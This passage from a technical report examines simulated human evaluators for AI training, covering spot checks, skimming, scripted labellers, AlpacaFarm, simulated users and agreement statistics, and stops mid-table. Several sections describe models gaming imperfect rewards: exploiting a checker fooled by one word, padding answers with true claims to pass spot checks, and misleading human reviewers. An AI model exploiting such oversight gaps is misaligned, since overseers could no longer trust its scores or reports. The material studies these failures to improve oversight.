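The pilot then provides the settings, such as how many checks to run and which kinds of input to use. Taking these from what evaluators did is safer than adjusting them until the stand-in's verdicts match the evaluators' verdicts. With enough adjustable settings, a builder can match the verdicts in a small pilot by chance, and the resulting rule may work badly on new outputs.

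Evaluators check outputs in different ways, so the stand-in's behavior should vary too. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators without this variability were very easy for a reward model to imitate. A simple method is to pick one of the pilot's participants at random for each output and apply all of that person's recorded habits. If the builder instead draws the number of tests and the amount of reading separately, the stand-in may test like the most careful tester and read like the least careful reader, even if nobody in the pilot did both.

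Finally, the builder should set some of the pilot data aside and use it only to test the finished stand-in. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a simulated user that corrects a coding agent, and tests it on records from five AI researchers that were kept separate from the user profiles in the main experiments. The records included 357 moments when a researcher had corrected the agent and 433 similar moments when they had not, so a simulator that objected to everything would have done badly. By a stricter measure, the simulated correction identified the same underlying preference as the researcher's in 66.8% of cases. A stand-in for program checking can likewise correctly reject a program but for the wrong reason. Ideally, the builder should set aside all the verdicts from some people and all the verdicts on some problems, because verdicts from the same person or on the same problem tend to be alike,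 and sharing them between building and testing would make the test too easy.

### Sample tests

Suppose each test an evaluator runs has a probability p of exposing a certain bug, independently of the other tests. The probability that k tests all miss it is

(1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, two tests miss the bug 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and three miss it 34% of the time.

The average number of tests is not enough to calculate a group's miss rate. If 60% of evaluators run two tests and 40% run three, the average is 2.4 and the group misses the bug 43% of the time. If 40% run no tests and 60% run four, the average is still 2.4, but the group misses it 54% of the time. Each extra test catches less than the one before, so a colleague's additional tests can't make up for someone who runs none. A builder who knows only the average will therefore tend to make the stand-in too strict.

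Averaging over bugs causes a larger error. Suppose a simple test exposes half of all bugs with a probability of 0.6 and can never expose the other half, because only large inputs trigger them. The average probability is still 0.3, but two simple tests now miss 58% of bugs (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5). Ten simple tests would still miss 50%, whereas the formula with p = 0.3 predicts 3%.

The builder can estimate these probabilities from the pilot by running a collection of wrong programs for the same problems on the inputs that evaluators typed. Sorting the results by kind of bug shows which kinds the inputs sometimes catch and which they never catch. If the pilot covers the same problems as the training run, the stand-in can use the recorded inputs directly and doesn't need a ranking based on the base model.

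### Spot checks

People who review a long text often look up only a few of its claims. No published stand-in appears to copy this habit, or skimming, the way the two-test rule copies testing, so the procedures below for both were devised for this report.

A spot-checking stand-in picks b of the text's n claims at random, checks them, and approves the text if it finds nothing false. If f of the claims are false, the probability of missing all of them is

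C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from n. For 3 checks on a text with 20 claims, 2 of them false, this is 816 / 1,140, or 72%. The same result comes from multiplying the chances that each check in turn lands on a true claim (18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18).

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this formula to calculate how far a reader should trust a text that has passed a partial check. If half of all texts contain no false claims and the other half contain 2 among 20, a text that passes 3 checks has only a 58% chance of being fully accurate. In their simulations with 5 checks and 2 false claims, adding true claims to lengthen the text from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of inaccurate texts that passed from 22% to 88%. To be 80% sure of a text that passed, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. A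 model trained on a spot-checking reward could therefore raise its score by padding its answers with true but unnecessary statements.

Their simulations used claims with known labels and assumed that the reviewer recognises every false claim they check. A stand-in needs a more realistic recognition rate, taken from the pilot. If evaluators recognise 70% of the false claims they check, the miss rate in the example rises from 72% to 80%.

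The pilot should also record which claims people choose. Evaluators may prefer claims that come early, look surprising, or contain a number they can search for. If they always check the first three, the miss rate is still 72% as long as the false claims are scattered at random. But they never catch an error after the third claim, and a stand-in that copies them will approve every text whose errors all come after that.

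### Skimming

A builder can imitate a reader who skims by hiding part of the text from an automatic judge, such as a language model that looks for errors. Some evidence suggests this would have a large effect. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what automatic judges saw on seven benchmarks. What the judges saw mattered more than the choice among three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold.

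De Langis and colleagues' reading data can supply a starting value. Annotators skipped an average of 15.6 words in the response they chose, and chosen responses averaged 142 words, so the stand-in should hide about 11% of such a response, with more of the hidden words coming from the end. For example, it could hide none of the first quarter, 5% of the second, 10% of the third and 29% of the last, which comes to 15.6 words in a 142-word response. The total comes from the data, but the split between quarters is invented, and a builder would take it from the pilot.

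However, hiding scattered words is unlikely to work well, because a language model can often guess a missing word from the words around it. Hiding continuous passages is closer to what happens when someone stops reading. If 30% of evaluators stop 52 words before the end and the others read everything, the average number of unread words is again 15.6. That 30% would miss an error 40 words from the end, whereas all evaluators would see it if each stopped 16 words early. The judge should also treat hidden text as acceptable, because otherwise it might reject a cut-off answer as incomplete.

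Another difficulty is that annotators skipped more of the responses they rejected, but the stand-in has to hide text before it has chosen which response to reject. It could hide the same share of both, about 14% on these figures. Or it could compare the opening passages first and then hide more of the response with the weaker opening. The second option is probably closer to what people do.

Research on ordinary reading could help refine the procedure. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) models word skipping in 459 readers of several languages and distinguishes words that a reader skips at first from words that the reader never looks at. A skimming stand-in should hide only the words that are never looked at, since people can go back to the others. But these readers weren't evaluators deciding whether to approve something, so their data can't replace a pilot.

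### Fixed and randomised rules as rewards

The two-test rule is fixed, so it runs the same tests every time the model attempts a given problem. A randomised rule would draw new tests for each attempt. Both rules may pass the same share of wrong programs across a varied set, but the same program's reward can change between attempts only under the randomised rule.

Under the fixed rule, the cinema program that gives change only as three 25s gets a reward of 1 every time, just like a correct program. If the rule instead draws two of the five queues at random, the faulty program passes only when the draw avoids queues C and E. This happens in 3 of the 10 possible pairs, so its average reward falls to 0.3. However, this random rule is no longer a faithful stand-in, because students would hardly ever enter a queue of 100,000 people. If one evaluator in ten tries a queue like C and nobody tries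 one like E, a faithful randomised rule gives the faulty program an average reward of 0.9, a small but consistent disadvantage relative to the correct program.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and finds a similar pattern. When errors are random, correct outputs still receive a higher reward on average than wrong ones. The difference is 1 minus the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts minus the share of correct outputs that it rejects. For a rule that misses 49% of bugs and never rejects a correct program, the difference is 0.51. Random errors mostly slow learning. Errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop the model from improving or make it worse, sometimes even when they are rare at the start.

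In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this with sums of several decimal numbers. Their checker was accurate except that it also approved any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number. One model solved only 0.6% of new problems after this training, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the checker made this error 80% of the time, training was much slower than normal but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally, probably because a wrong answer containing the word then earned an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer always earned 1.

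Lowering the probability to 50% also halves the number of errors on those answers, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Another of their comparisons helps to isolate it. The same model solved 82.2% of problems when trained with a checker that approved wrong answers at random half the time. It solved 69.2% when the checker always approved answers within 10% of the right value, because it learned to give near misses and soon received full reward for almost every answer.

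But a fixed rule doesn't always do visible damage. Zhang trained small language models on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. The same wrong programs passed the smaller set every time they appeared. In the main experiment, this inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but after 400 steps the models trained on the two sets differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. The share of wrong programs that earned a reward also did not grow during training. Zhang could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs by sampling solutions from the base model before training and counting those that passed the smaller set but failed the larger one. A builder can run the same check on a two-test rule.

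The two experiments probably had different results because a general trick was easier to find in one than in the other. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, one word fooled the checker on every sum, whereas each of Zhang's tasks had its own gaps. The two-test rule falls between these cases. Its tests change from problem to problem, but they are nearly always easy, so a model could earn rewards on many problems by handling small inputs and neglecting the rest. Zhang's short runs with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters can't show whether a larger model would learn to do this.

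Randomising the checks gives wide coverage, but slowly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a reviewer who checks a schedule against 100 requirements, one random requirement at a time, and carries out each check correctly with a probability of 0.9. The reviewer needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%. No evaluator would do that for one output. But if a model makes the same mistake in thousands of outputs over a training run, random checking will apply the relevant check many times, even with only two checks per output.

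A stand-in that should reproduce human errors should randomise only the checks that varied between evaluators in the pilot. If some evaluators try a queue that needs a 50 as change and others don't, the stand-in should sometimes try one too. If nobody enters a long queue, the stand-in shouldn't either, because even an occasional long queue would penalise slow programs that every evaluator would have approved.

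## Stand-ins made from scripted labellers and language models

Researchers often use scripted labellers or prompted language models as stand-ins, instead of rules based on evaluators' habits. A scripted labeller starts from the right answer and adds errors to it, so its author has to guess what human errors are like. A prompted language model judges the output itself, and anyone who uses one as a stand-in assumes that its mistakes resemble people's. Both are quicker to set up than a pilot study, and researchers have compared both with real people.

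### Errors added to a known reward

Scripted labellers come from research on games and simulated robots, where software computes a true reward, such as the game score. Researchers hide this reward from the agent (the program learning to act) and give it to a short script. The script compares two clips of the agent's behaviour and prefers the one with the higher total reward. In earlier work the script was always right. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this unrealistic, defined five departures from it and tested them one at a time.

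| Labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with the higher reward |
| Stochastic | Usually prefers the better clip, but less reliably when the two are close |
| Mistake | Reverses the right answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the clips are close |
| Myopic | Gives each moment 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the end of the clip counts most |

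The stochastic labeller uses the reward-model formula with one addition, a number β that sets how reliable the labeller is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R is a clip's total reward. With β = 1, as in B-Pref, a clip better by 3 points wins 95% of the time, and one better by 0.1 points wins 52%. The mistake labeller, by contrast, is as likely to reverse an obvious answer as a close one.

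Lee and colleagues trained agents with two learning algorithms. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skip and equal labellers but often did badly with the two that give wrong answers at random. On a simulated four-legged robot, the labellers that skip pairs or call ties worked better than the perfect one.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each of these errors, on its own, may not exactly model real behaviour. The myopic labeller shows the risk of guessing how people behave. It is based on the assumption that people remember the end of a clip best, but the annotators in de Langis and colleagues' reading study skipped more words towards the end of a response. Video and text may well differ in this respect, and only observing people can show whether they do. Later researchers have still reused the scripts, for example in *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for learning from noisy preferences.

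Suppose a builder wrote such a labeller for the cinema puzzle, and it approved every program that passed the full test suite plus a random 30% of wrong programs. Its false positive rate would almost exactly match the students'. But it would approve the program that always prints "yes" as often as the one that gives change only as three 25s, although a student's two easy queues expose only the first. Correct programs would get a higher average reward than either, so training would still favour them. A researcher who used this labeller to study oversight failures would probably find very few.

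### Where people depart from the script

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine Atari games with labels from either a perfect script or human contractors. Both compared clips of about 1.7 seconds. The resulting agents performed similarly in most games, but human labels gave better results in Beamrider and clearly worse ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

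The contractors mislabelled 5 to 10% of the comparisons. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added random mistakes to the script's labels. Mistakes at those rates had little effect in most games but did serious damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

Other differences were systematic. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors punished deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent learned to be passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. A script that reverses 10% of its answers would not have produced either behaviour. Whether the contractors were wrong depends on their role, in Coyne's sense. Favouring a player who avoids dying is a mistake only if the task was to judge by the score.

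*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared a perfect scripted labeller with a crowd of more than 2,000 people. The task was to train a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and their majority verdict became the label.

In the first round, the crowd and the script labelled the same clips and agreed on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Even so, the crowd's labels produced better agents on all three tasks at this stage. Metcalf and colleagues suggest this was because the crowd sometimes called a tie, which the script never did. This fits the results for ties in B-Pref.

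The two sets of agents then performed similarly until the tenth and last round of labels, after which the script's agents did better. In the remaining training, the script's agents earned 96% as much reward for standing as an agent trained directly on the true reward, while the crowd's agents earned 61%. The gaps were smaller for walking (91% against 80%) and running (60% against 53%).

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide an agent once its behaviour is nearly right. But people also agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from about 0.1 to 0.45. Confusion alone would not increase agreement. People may have shared an idea of good movement that the hand-written reward did not include, or they may have overlooked the same things. Either way, a script seems a reasonable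 substitute for people while outputs are poor, but less reliable when outputs are nearly right, which is also when evaluators' oversights matter most.

### AlpacaFarm's prompted annotators

A scripted labeller needs a true reward, and most written answers have none. Dubois and colleagues therefore used language models to choose between answers when they built AlpacaFarm in 2023. Their pool had 13 simulated annotators, five running on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples, and two of them told the model to prefer long or short answers.

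To produce training labels, the simulator also reversed 25% of the preferences. This is equivalent to replacing half of them with coin tosses, so the simulator had to query a language model for only half of the comparisons. That halved the cost per thousand from $12 to $6. (The paper puts the saving over crowdworkers at 50-fold in one place and 45-fold in another.)

The random reversals mattered more than the variety of annotators. A single GPT-4 prompt with reversals reproduced the decline that sets in when models train too long on human labels, but the 13 annotators without reversals did not. The researchers chose a reversal rate of 25% because it was the lowest they tried that produced the decline; at 17.5%, models kept improving. So they tuned the rate to give the expected result rather than measuring it from annotators' behaviour. The total variability was still roughly right. A single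 simulated judgment differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt without reversals.

AlpacaFarm was meant to help researchers choose between training methods, so its main test was whether the methods ranked in the same order in simulation as with people. Dubois and colleagues trained models on simulated preferences and had the simulator compare their answers with those of a fixed reference model. They then repeated the process with human preferences and human judges. Across 11 systems, including some existing models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 means the order is identical. Among only the models they had trained themselves, it was 0.94.

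The simulator was better at ranking the systems than at estimating how far apart they were. It gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61% and the best model trained in the study 47%, whereas people gave them 53% and 55%. The human win rates ranged from 6.5% to 69.8%, and systems that far apart are easy to rank. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore only weak evidence that the simulator could separate two methods of similar quality.

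Some of the simulator's biases matched people's. Crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. Only the language models tended to prefer whichever answer came first in the prompt and answers written by the same model as the annotator. Randomising the order deals with the order bias, but the preference for the annotator's own model is harder to remove and would distort any comparison that included that model.

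AlpacaFarm is now mainly of historical interest because the models behind it are several generations old. Dubois and colleagues themselves referred readers who wanted better automatic annotators to AlpacaEval, a tool released in 2023 for comparing models' answers. Much of the newer work on simulated people is about users who hold whole conversations with an AI agent.

### Simulated users

In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models. They scored each model from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures, covering how it conversed, how often the agent succeeded with it and how it rated the agent afterwards. The best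 model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another in the same way scored 92.7.

The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded 64% of the time with people and up to 78% with simulated customers. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored only 47 to 67.

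These systems simulate users, not evaluators. A customer wants a problem solved, while an evaluator looks for faults in finished work, so the findings about politeness and complaints don't carry over directly. Zhou and colleagues also tested language models as raters, and those findings do apply to evaluators. When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, the model overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Because the errors run in opposite directions, subtracting a constant from every score would not correct them.

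In the same study, participants judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check had failed. If the check is right, that is more than twice the false positive rate of the students in Wen and colleagues' study. A likely reason is that customers see only the conversation, while the check uses the shop's or airline's database. However, later audits found faults in the benchmark's tasks and rewards, so some of these conversations may have been successful.

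*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages only three runs, but the difference is too large to be explained by variation between runs. The newer model may be better at playing the customer, or it may have seen the benchmark in training.

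They also recruited people in four countries for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. The first gap is partly an effect of selection, because an agent that fails a task in all five runs will often succeed in a sixth. The second gap is harder to explain by selection. Simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English, where the average error was 20 percentage points, than for speakers of Standard American English, where it was 12.

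Anyone building a simulated evaluator should run it on more than one language model and treat any conclusion that changes with the model as unproven. They should also test it against verdicts from the kind of people it is meant to imitate, since a model that resembles one group may be a poor match for another.

A simulated evaluator can also be too capable to be a good stand-in. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) had a language model look for usability problems by working through tasks in mobile apps. The model completed more tasks than people did and reported fewer navigation problems. A designer who relied on it would have missed some of the places where people get lost.

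### Grounding a simulated evaluator in records of real people

A builder can supply records of real evaluators instead of relying on what a model has learned about evaluators in general. Nguyen, van den Brandt and Gehlenborg (2026) did this in *Sycamore* for a search engine that helps geneticists find charts to adapt. They used earlier interviews with 20 people who make such charts, which researchers had divided into 3,270 labelled excerpts.

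Each of Sycamore's seven simulated evaluators has a profile, such as "software engineer", and can use excerpts only from interviewees who fit it. When an evaluator must answer a question or react to a search result, the software finds the five most similar excerpts and discards any below a fixed similarity threshold. A language model then writes an answer from the remaining excerpts and names the interviewees it relied on. If no excerpts remain, the software returns a standard non-answer.

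The seven grounded evaluators declined to answer on 48 of 91 turns, and profiles based on fewer interviewees tended to decline more. Nguyen and colleagues also ran seven evaluators with only a general description of a genomics researcher. These never declined, and all seven ranked searching by the code that specifies a chart first, while the grounded evaluators split four to three between code and images. Seven human experts in an earlier study had generally preferred images, so the grounded group was closer to them, but it still missed the experts' worry that the code could intimidate beginners.

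This is a small, exploratory comparison. The grounded evaluators had more specific profiles as well as excerpts, so Nguyen and colleagues cannot isolate the effect of the excerpts. They also say that such evaluators cannot replace people.

Sycamore's excerpts record what people said about their work. A stand-in for someone who checks programs would need records of checking, such as the test logs and think-aloud transcripts from a pilot study. When the model had to judge a new program, the software could retrieve what a particular student did with similar ones. When the stand-in gave no answer in an experiment, the researcher could send the program to a person. But a training run needs a score for every output, and about half would have none unless the builder added a fallback rule.

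### Telling a model to be hurried or careless

A much cheaper approach is to prompt a language model to act as a student with ten minutes and little patience. No published test appears to have compared such a model with hurried evaluators on the same outputs, and the closest available evidence is discouraging.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini that described how real customers had differed from simulated ones, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features of the conversations became more like those of real customers, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates became less realistic. The researchers note that a small first attempt cannot show that prompting never works. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), language models marked errors in summaries. They marked more errors when they were told to be more lenient and shown an example of a correct summary.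 The two changes were made at the same time, so either could have been responsible.

Personas (descriptions of the person a model should imitate) seem to affect style more than reasoning. In *What Would GPT Click* (2026), which simulated where people first click on a web page, very detailed personas and a reasoning model made the answers more believable but hardly more accurate. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) found that models with different personas expressed plausibly different preferences, but the differences largely disappeared on problems that took several steps to solve. With GPT-5, a statistical test found no difference between personas. Checking a program also takes several steps. More detail about a person doesn't reliably help either. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tested simulated survey respondents, richer profiles improved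 some models' predictions and worsened others'.

Telling a language model to hurry may not make it miss the same faults as a hurried student. The student misses the fault in the cinema program because they never try a queue that needs a 50 as change, but the model still has the whole program in front of it. If it finds the fault, it has to predict whether a student would have found it, which is a different task from checking carelessly. If it just gives more wrong verdicts, they may not be on the programs that students get wrong. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) makes the same point about simulated research participants, for whom generic wrong answers can be as unfaithful as correct ones. Limiting what the model can see or do, for example by letting it run only two tests, is therefore more promising than telling it to be careless.

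A builder who wants to try the prompt anyway can compare the model's errors with random ones. Suppose students approve 30 of 100 wrong programs, and the hurried model also approves 30. If the model's errors were unrelated to the students', about 9 programs would appear on both lists. An overlap of 20 would suggest that the prompt reproduces some of the students' oversights, while an overlap of 10 would be about what the builder could get by approving wrong programs at random. Some programs fool almost everyone, so the builder should also run the model without the instruction to hurry, to check whether the instruction increases the overlap.

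### Choosing a kind of stand-in

The choice of stand-in depends mainly on which errors matter. A scripted labeller is enough to test whether a training method tolerates noise. To study blind spots, researchers need a stand-in that makes errors on the same outputs as people do. A rule based on people's checking habits is a better choice for this, as is a reward model fitted to human verdicts if thousands already exist. A prompted language model is the easiest to set up for written answers, but its errors need the most checking against people's.

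| Kind | Data needed | Cost | Transparency | Errors it reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit-based rule | A pilot study, often with 30 or more people, and checks that software can run | The pilot, then very little per verdict | Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will miss | Oversights that follow from the recorded habits, and no others |
| Scripted labeller | The true reward or correctness of every output | Almost nothing once the true reward exists | Anyone can read the script | Random slips, errors on close calls and any bias its author writes in |
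| Prompted model | None to start, but human verdicts to test it; records of real people if grounded | $6 to $12 per thousand comparisons in AlpacaFarm | Anyone can read the prompt, but it doesn't explain individual verdicts | Some shared preferences, such as for length, mixed with the model's own errors and any added noise |
| Fitted reward model | Usually thousands of human verdicts | Up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for labels, then little per verdict | Nobody can read the habits from its parameters | Regular errors in the labels, including habits nobody noticed, plus errors in fitting |

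## Comparing the stand-in with human judgments

Someone has to check that a stand-in of any kind gives the same verdicts as people. The simplest way is to take outputs that both the stand-in and a person have judged and count how often each combination of verdicts occurs. Suppose a student and a stand-in have judged the same 100 programs.

| | Student approves | Student rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
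| Stand-in approves | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Stand-in rejects | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (45 + 35) / 100, or 80%. Some of these matches would happen by chance. If the stand-in approved 60% of programs without running them, and the student approved half, they would both approve 30% and both reject 20%, so they would agree half the time.

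Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement and rescales the rest, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Krippendorff's alpha is similar but measures disagreement, and it estimates chance disagreement from all the verdicts pooled. The 200 verdicts in the table include 110 approvals and 90 rejections, so two verdicts drawn at random differ 49.7% of the time (2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199)). The actual pairs differ 20% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.497, or 0.60. Alpha also works with more than two evaluators and with missing verdicts, which is useful when different students have judged different programs.

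The Pearson correlation measures how far two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. With approval counted as 1 and rejection as 0, it is

r = (P(both approve) − P(stand-in approves) × P(student approves)) / (s₁ × s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of verdicts, each equal to √(p(1 − p)) for an approval rate p. For the table this gives (0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50) / (0.49 × 0.50), or 0.61.

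Kappa, alpha and the correlation are close here because approvals and rejections are fairly balanced. When they aren't, raw agreement is misleading. If the student and the stand-in both approve the same 90 of the 100 programs, and each rejects 5 that the other approves, they agree 90% of the time, but the other three measures are all about −0.05. When evaluators give ratings, the correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between them, so a stand-in whose confidence was always 25 points higher than the student's would correlate perfectly with the student.

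*Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers designed kappa and alpha to check the reliability of human labels. Their corrections for chance deal with random errors, but a machine tends to make the same error every time. Alpha also assumes that the raters are interchangeable, when the builder of a stand-in is trying to find out whether it is interchangeable with human raters.

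### The published correlations

Wen and colleagues report three Pearson correlations for their two-test rule. For each correlation r, the table adds the raw agreement it would imply if half of all verdicts were approvals, (1 + r) / 2, and a 95% interval, assuming each correlation was calculated from 250 programs.

| Compared with a student's verdict | Correlation | Agreement with an even split | 95% interval for 250 programs |
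|---|---|---|---|
| Another student's verdict | 0.63 | 82% | 0.55 to 0.70 |
| The stand-in's verdict | 0.59 | 80% | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| True correctness | 0.49 | 75% | 0.39 to 0.58 |

On these figures, the stand-in disagrees with a student on about 20 programs in 100, while two students disagree with each other on 18 or 19. The stand-in also matches the students' judgments better than the full test suite does, as we would expect if it copies some of their oversights.

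Wen and colleagues don't say which programs they used to calculate the correlations. The main study used 250 problems, with one program from the base model and one from the trained model for each, and the correlations could come from all of these programs, only the base model's, or a separate set. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many programs were judged by two students, or whether they correlated yes-or-no verdicts or the five confidence levels.

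This matters because the 0.49 correlation doesn't fit well with the paper's other results. With an even split, it would mean that students misjudged about 25% of programs, but the reported error rates are 31.3% for the base model's programs and 45.7% for the trained model's. If students rejected about a third of the correct base-model programs, as estimated earlier, their verdicts on that model's programs would correlate with correctness at only about 0.35. Using confidence levels might explain some of the difference. A different sample might too, since the researchers focused on another set of questions earlier in the study, according to a footnote.

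Nobody appears to have measured the correlations again. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, re-examined the study's code and repeated some of the training, but not the work with human evaluators. They found that about 30% of the programming problems exceeded the model's input limit, so the model received only part of each. Programs written from incomplete problems are probably easy for both students and tests to reject, which would raise all three correlations.

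### The agreement ceiling

Even a perfect stand-in could not correlate perfectly with one student, because students disagree with one another. The highest correlation it could reach is called the agreement ceiling.

To calculate it, treat each verdict as a judgment that the students share plus an error that belongs to one student. The shared judgment on a program is the proportion of all such students who would approve it. If students are interchangeable and their individual errors are independent, two students' verdicts correlate only through the shared part. The correlation of 0.63 is then the fraction of the variance in verdicts that the shared judgment accounts for. A stand-in that predicted the shared judgment exactly would have no individual error of its own, and its correlation with one student would be the square root of that fraction:

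√0.63 ≈ 0.79

In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) derives this ceiling for ratings in general, including cases where raters disagree more about some items than others. The square of the ceiling should equal the correlation between two separate panels that rate the same items. Cumlin checked this by splitting the raters of existing datasets in half. For 4,974 speech clips, the predicted and actual correlations between the halves were both 0.80. The worst match among four datasets was 0.26 against 0.30. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

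The stand-in's correlation of 0.59 is therefore close to a second student's but well below the ceiling of 0.79. Matching a second student is a fairly low standard, because that student makes individual errors too. Dividing by the ceiling removes the first student's errors from the comparison. This gives a correlation with the shared judgment of 0.59 / 0.79, or about 0.74, for the stand-in and about 0.62 for true correctness. A single student's verdict correlates with the shared judgment at 0.79, so one student still predicts what students in general will say slightly better than the stand-in does.

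However, only a stand-in that can express degrees of approval is certain to be able to reach 0.79, and the two-test rule returns only yes or no. If either 90% or 10% of students would approve each program, a rule that sided with the majority would match a random student 90% of the time and reach the ceiling. If students were instead unanimous on 63% of programs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible correlation for a yes-or-no rule would be 0.63, because it could match no more than half of the verdicts on the divided programs. Then 0.59 would be nearly as good as such a rule could get. Two students would agree about 82% of the time in both cases, so it would take several verdicts on each program to show which case is closer to the truth.

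The ceiling also depends on how many people's verdicts the builder averages. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives a formula in which the variance from individual errors is divided by the number of ratings. With three students per program, the ceiling rises from 0.79 to 0.91, and the two-test rule's correlation with their average would rise to about 0.68 without any improvement in the rule. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of evaluators per verdict and the corresponding ceiling.

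Comparing a score with its ceiling can show where a stand-in needs work. Cumlin applied the method to a program that predicts how people will rate the quality of recorded speech. Over 2,500 clips it scored 0.87 against a ceiling of 0.95. On clips with bursts of distortion it scored only 0.39, but people agreed less about these clips, which lowered the ceiling to 0.70. The drop in score therefore comes partly from noisy ratings and partly from the program's weakness on these clips.

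The calculation fails if the evaluators are not interchangeable. Suppose half the students only test programs and the other half only read them. The stand-in might match the testers' judgments very well and the readers' poorly, and an average of 0.59 would describe neither group. Calculating the correlation separately for each student would show the difference.

### Sampling error

A correlation's confidence interval is easiest to calculate on a transformed scale, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), where the standard error is 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.59 and 250 programs, z is 0.678 and its standard error is 0.064. The 95% interval is 0.553 to 0.802 on that scale, or 0.50 to 0.67 as a correlation. The real interval is probably wider, because only ten students gave the verdicts and each student's verdicts tend to be alike.

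The correlation between students may be even less certain. If only 50 programs had two verdicts, the interval around 0.63 would run from 0.43 to 0.77, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.88.

The intervals for 0.59 and 0.49 overlap, but this doesn't show that the difference is due to chance. Both correlations use the same students' verdicts. A sample with many careless verdicts will tend to lower both, so the difference between them varies less than the separate intervals suggest. Comparing them requires a test for dependent correlations, such as Steiger's, which also uses the correlation between the stand-in and true correctness. Wen and colleagues don't report that correlation. With 250 programs, the p-value would be about 0.09 if it were 0.3 and about 0.01 if it were 0.7. Treating 0.59 and 0.49 as independent would give a p-value of 0.12.

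The missing value is probably towards the upper end, because every correct program passes the stand-in's two tests. If 35% of all programs are correct and the stand-in approves between 30% and 50% of the wrong ones, the missing value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If the sample really was that large, the stand-in's advantage over the full test suite would then be statistically significant, though only just at 0.5.

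### Same score, different errors

The student from the first section approves 36 of 40 correct programs and 18 of 60 wrong ones. The table compares this student with three stand-ins: the full test suite, a rule that runs two easy tests, and a scripted labeller with random errors. The numbers are invented.

| | Full suite | Two easy tests | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs approved, out of 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
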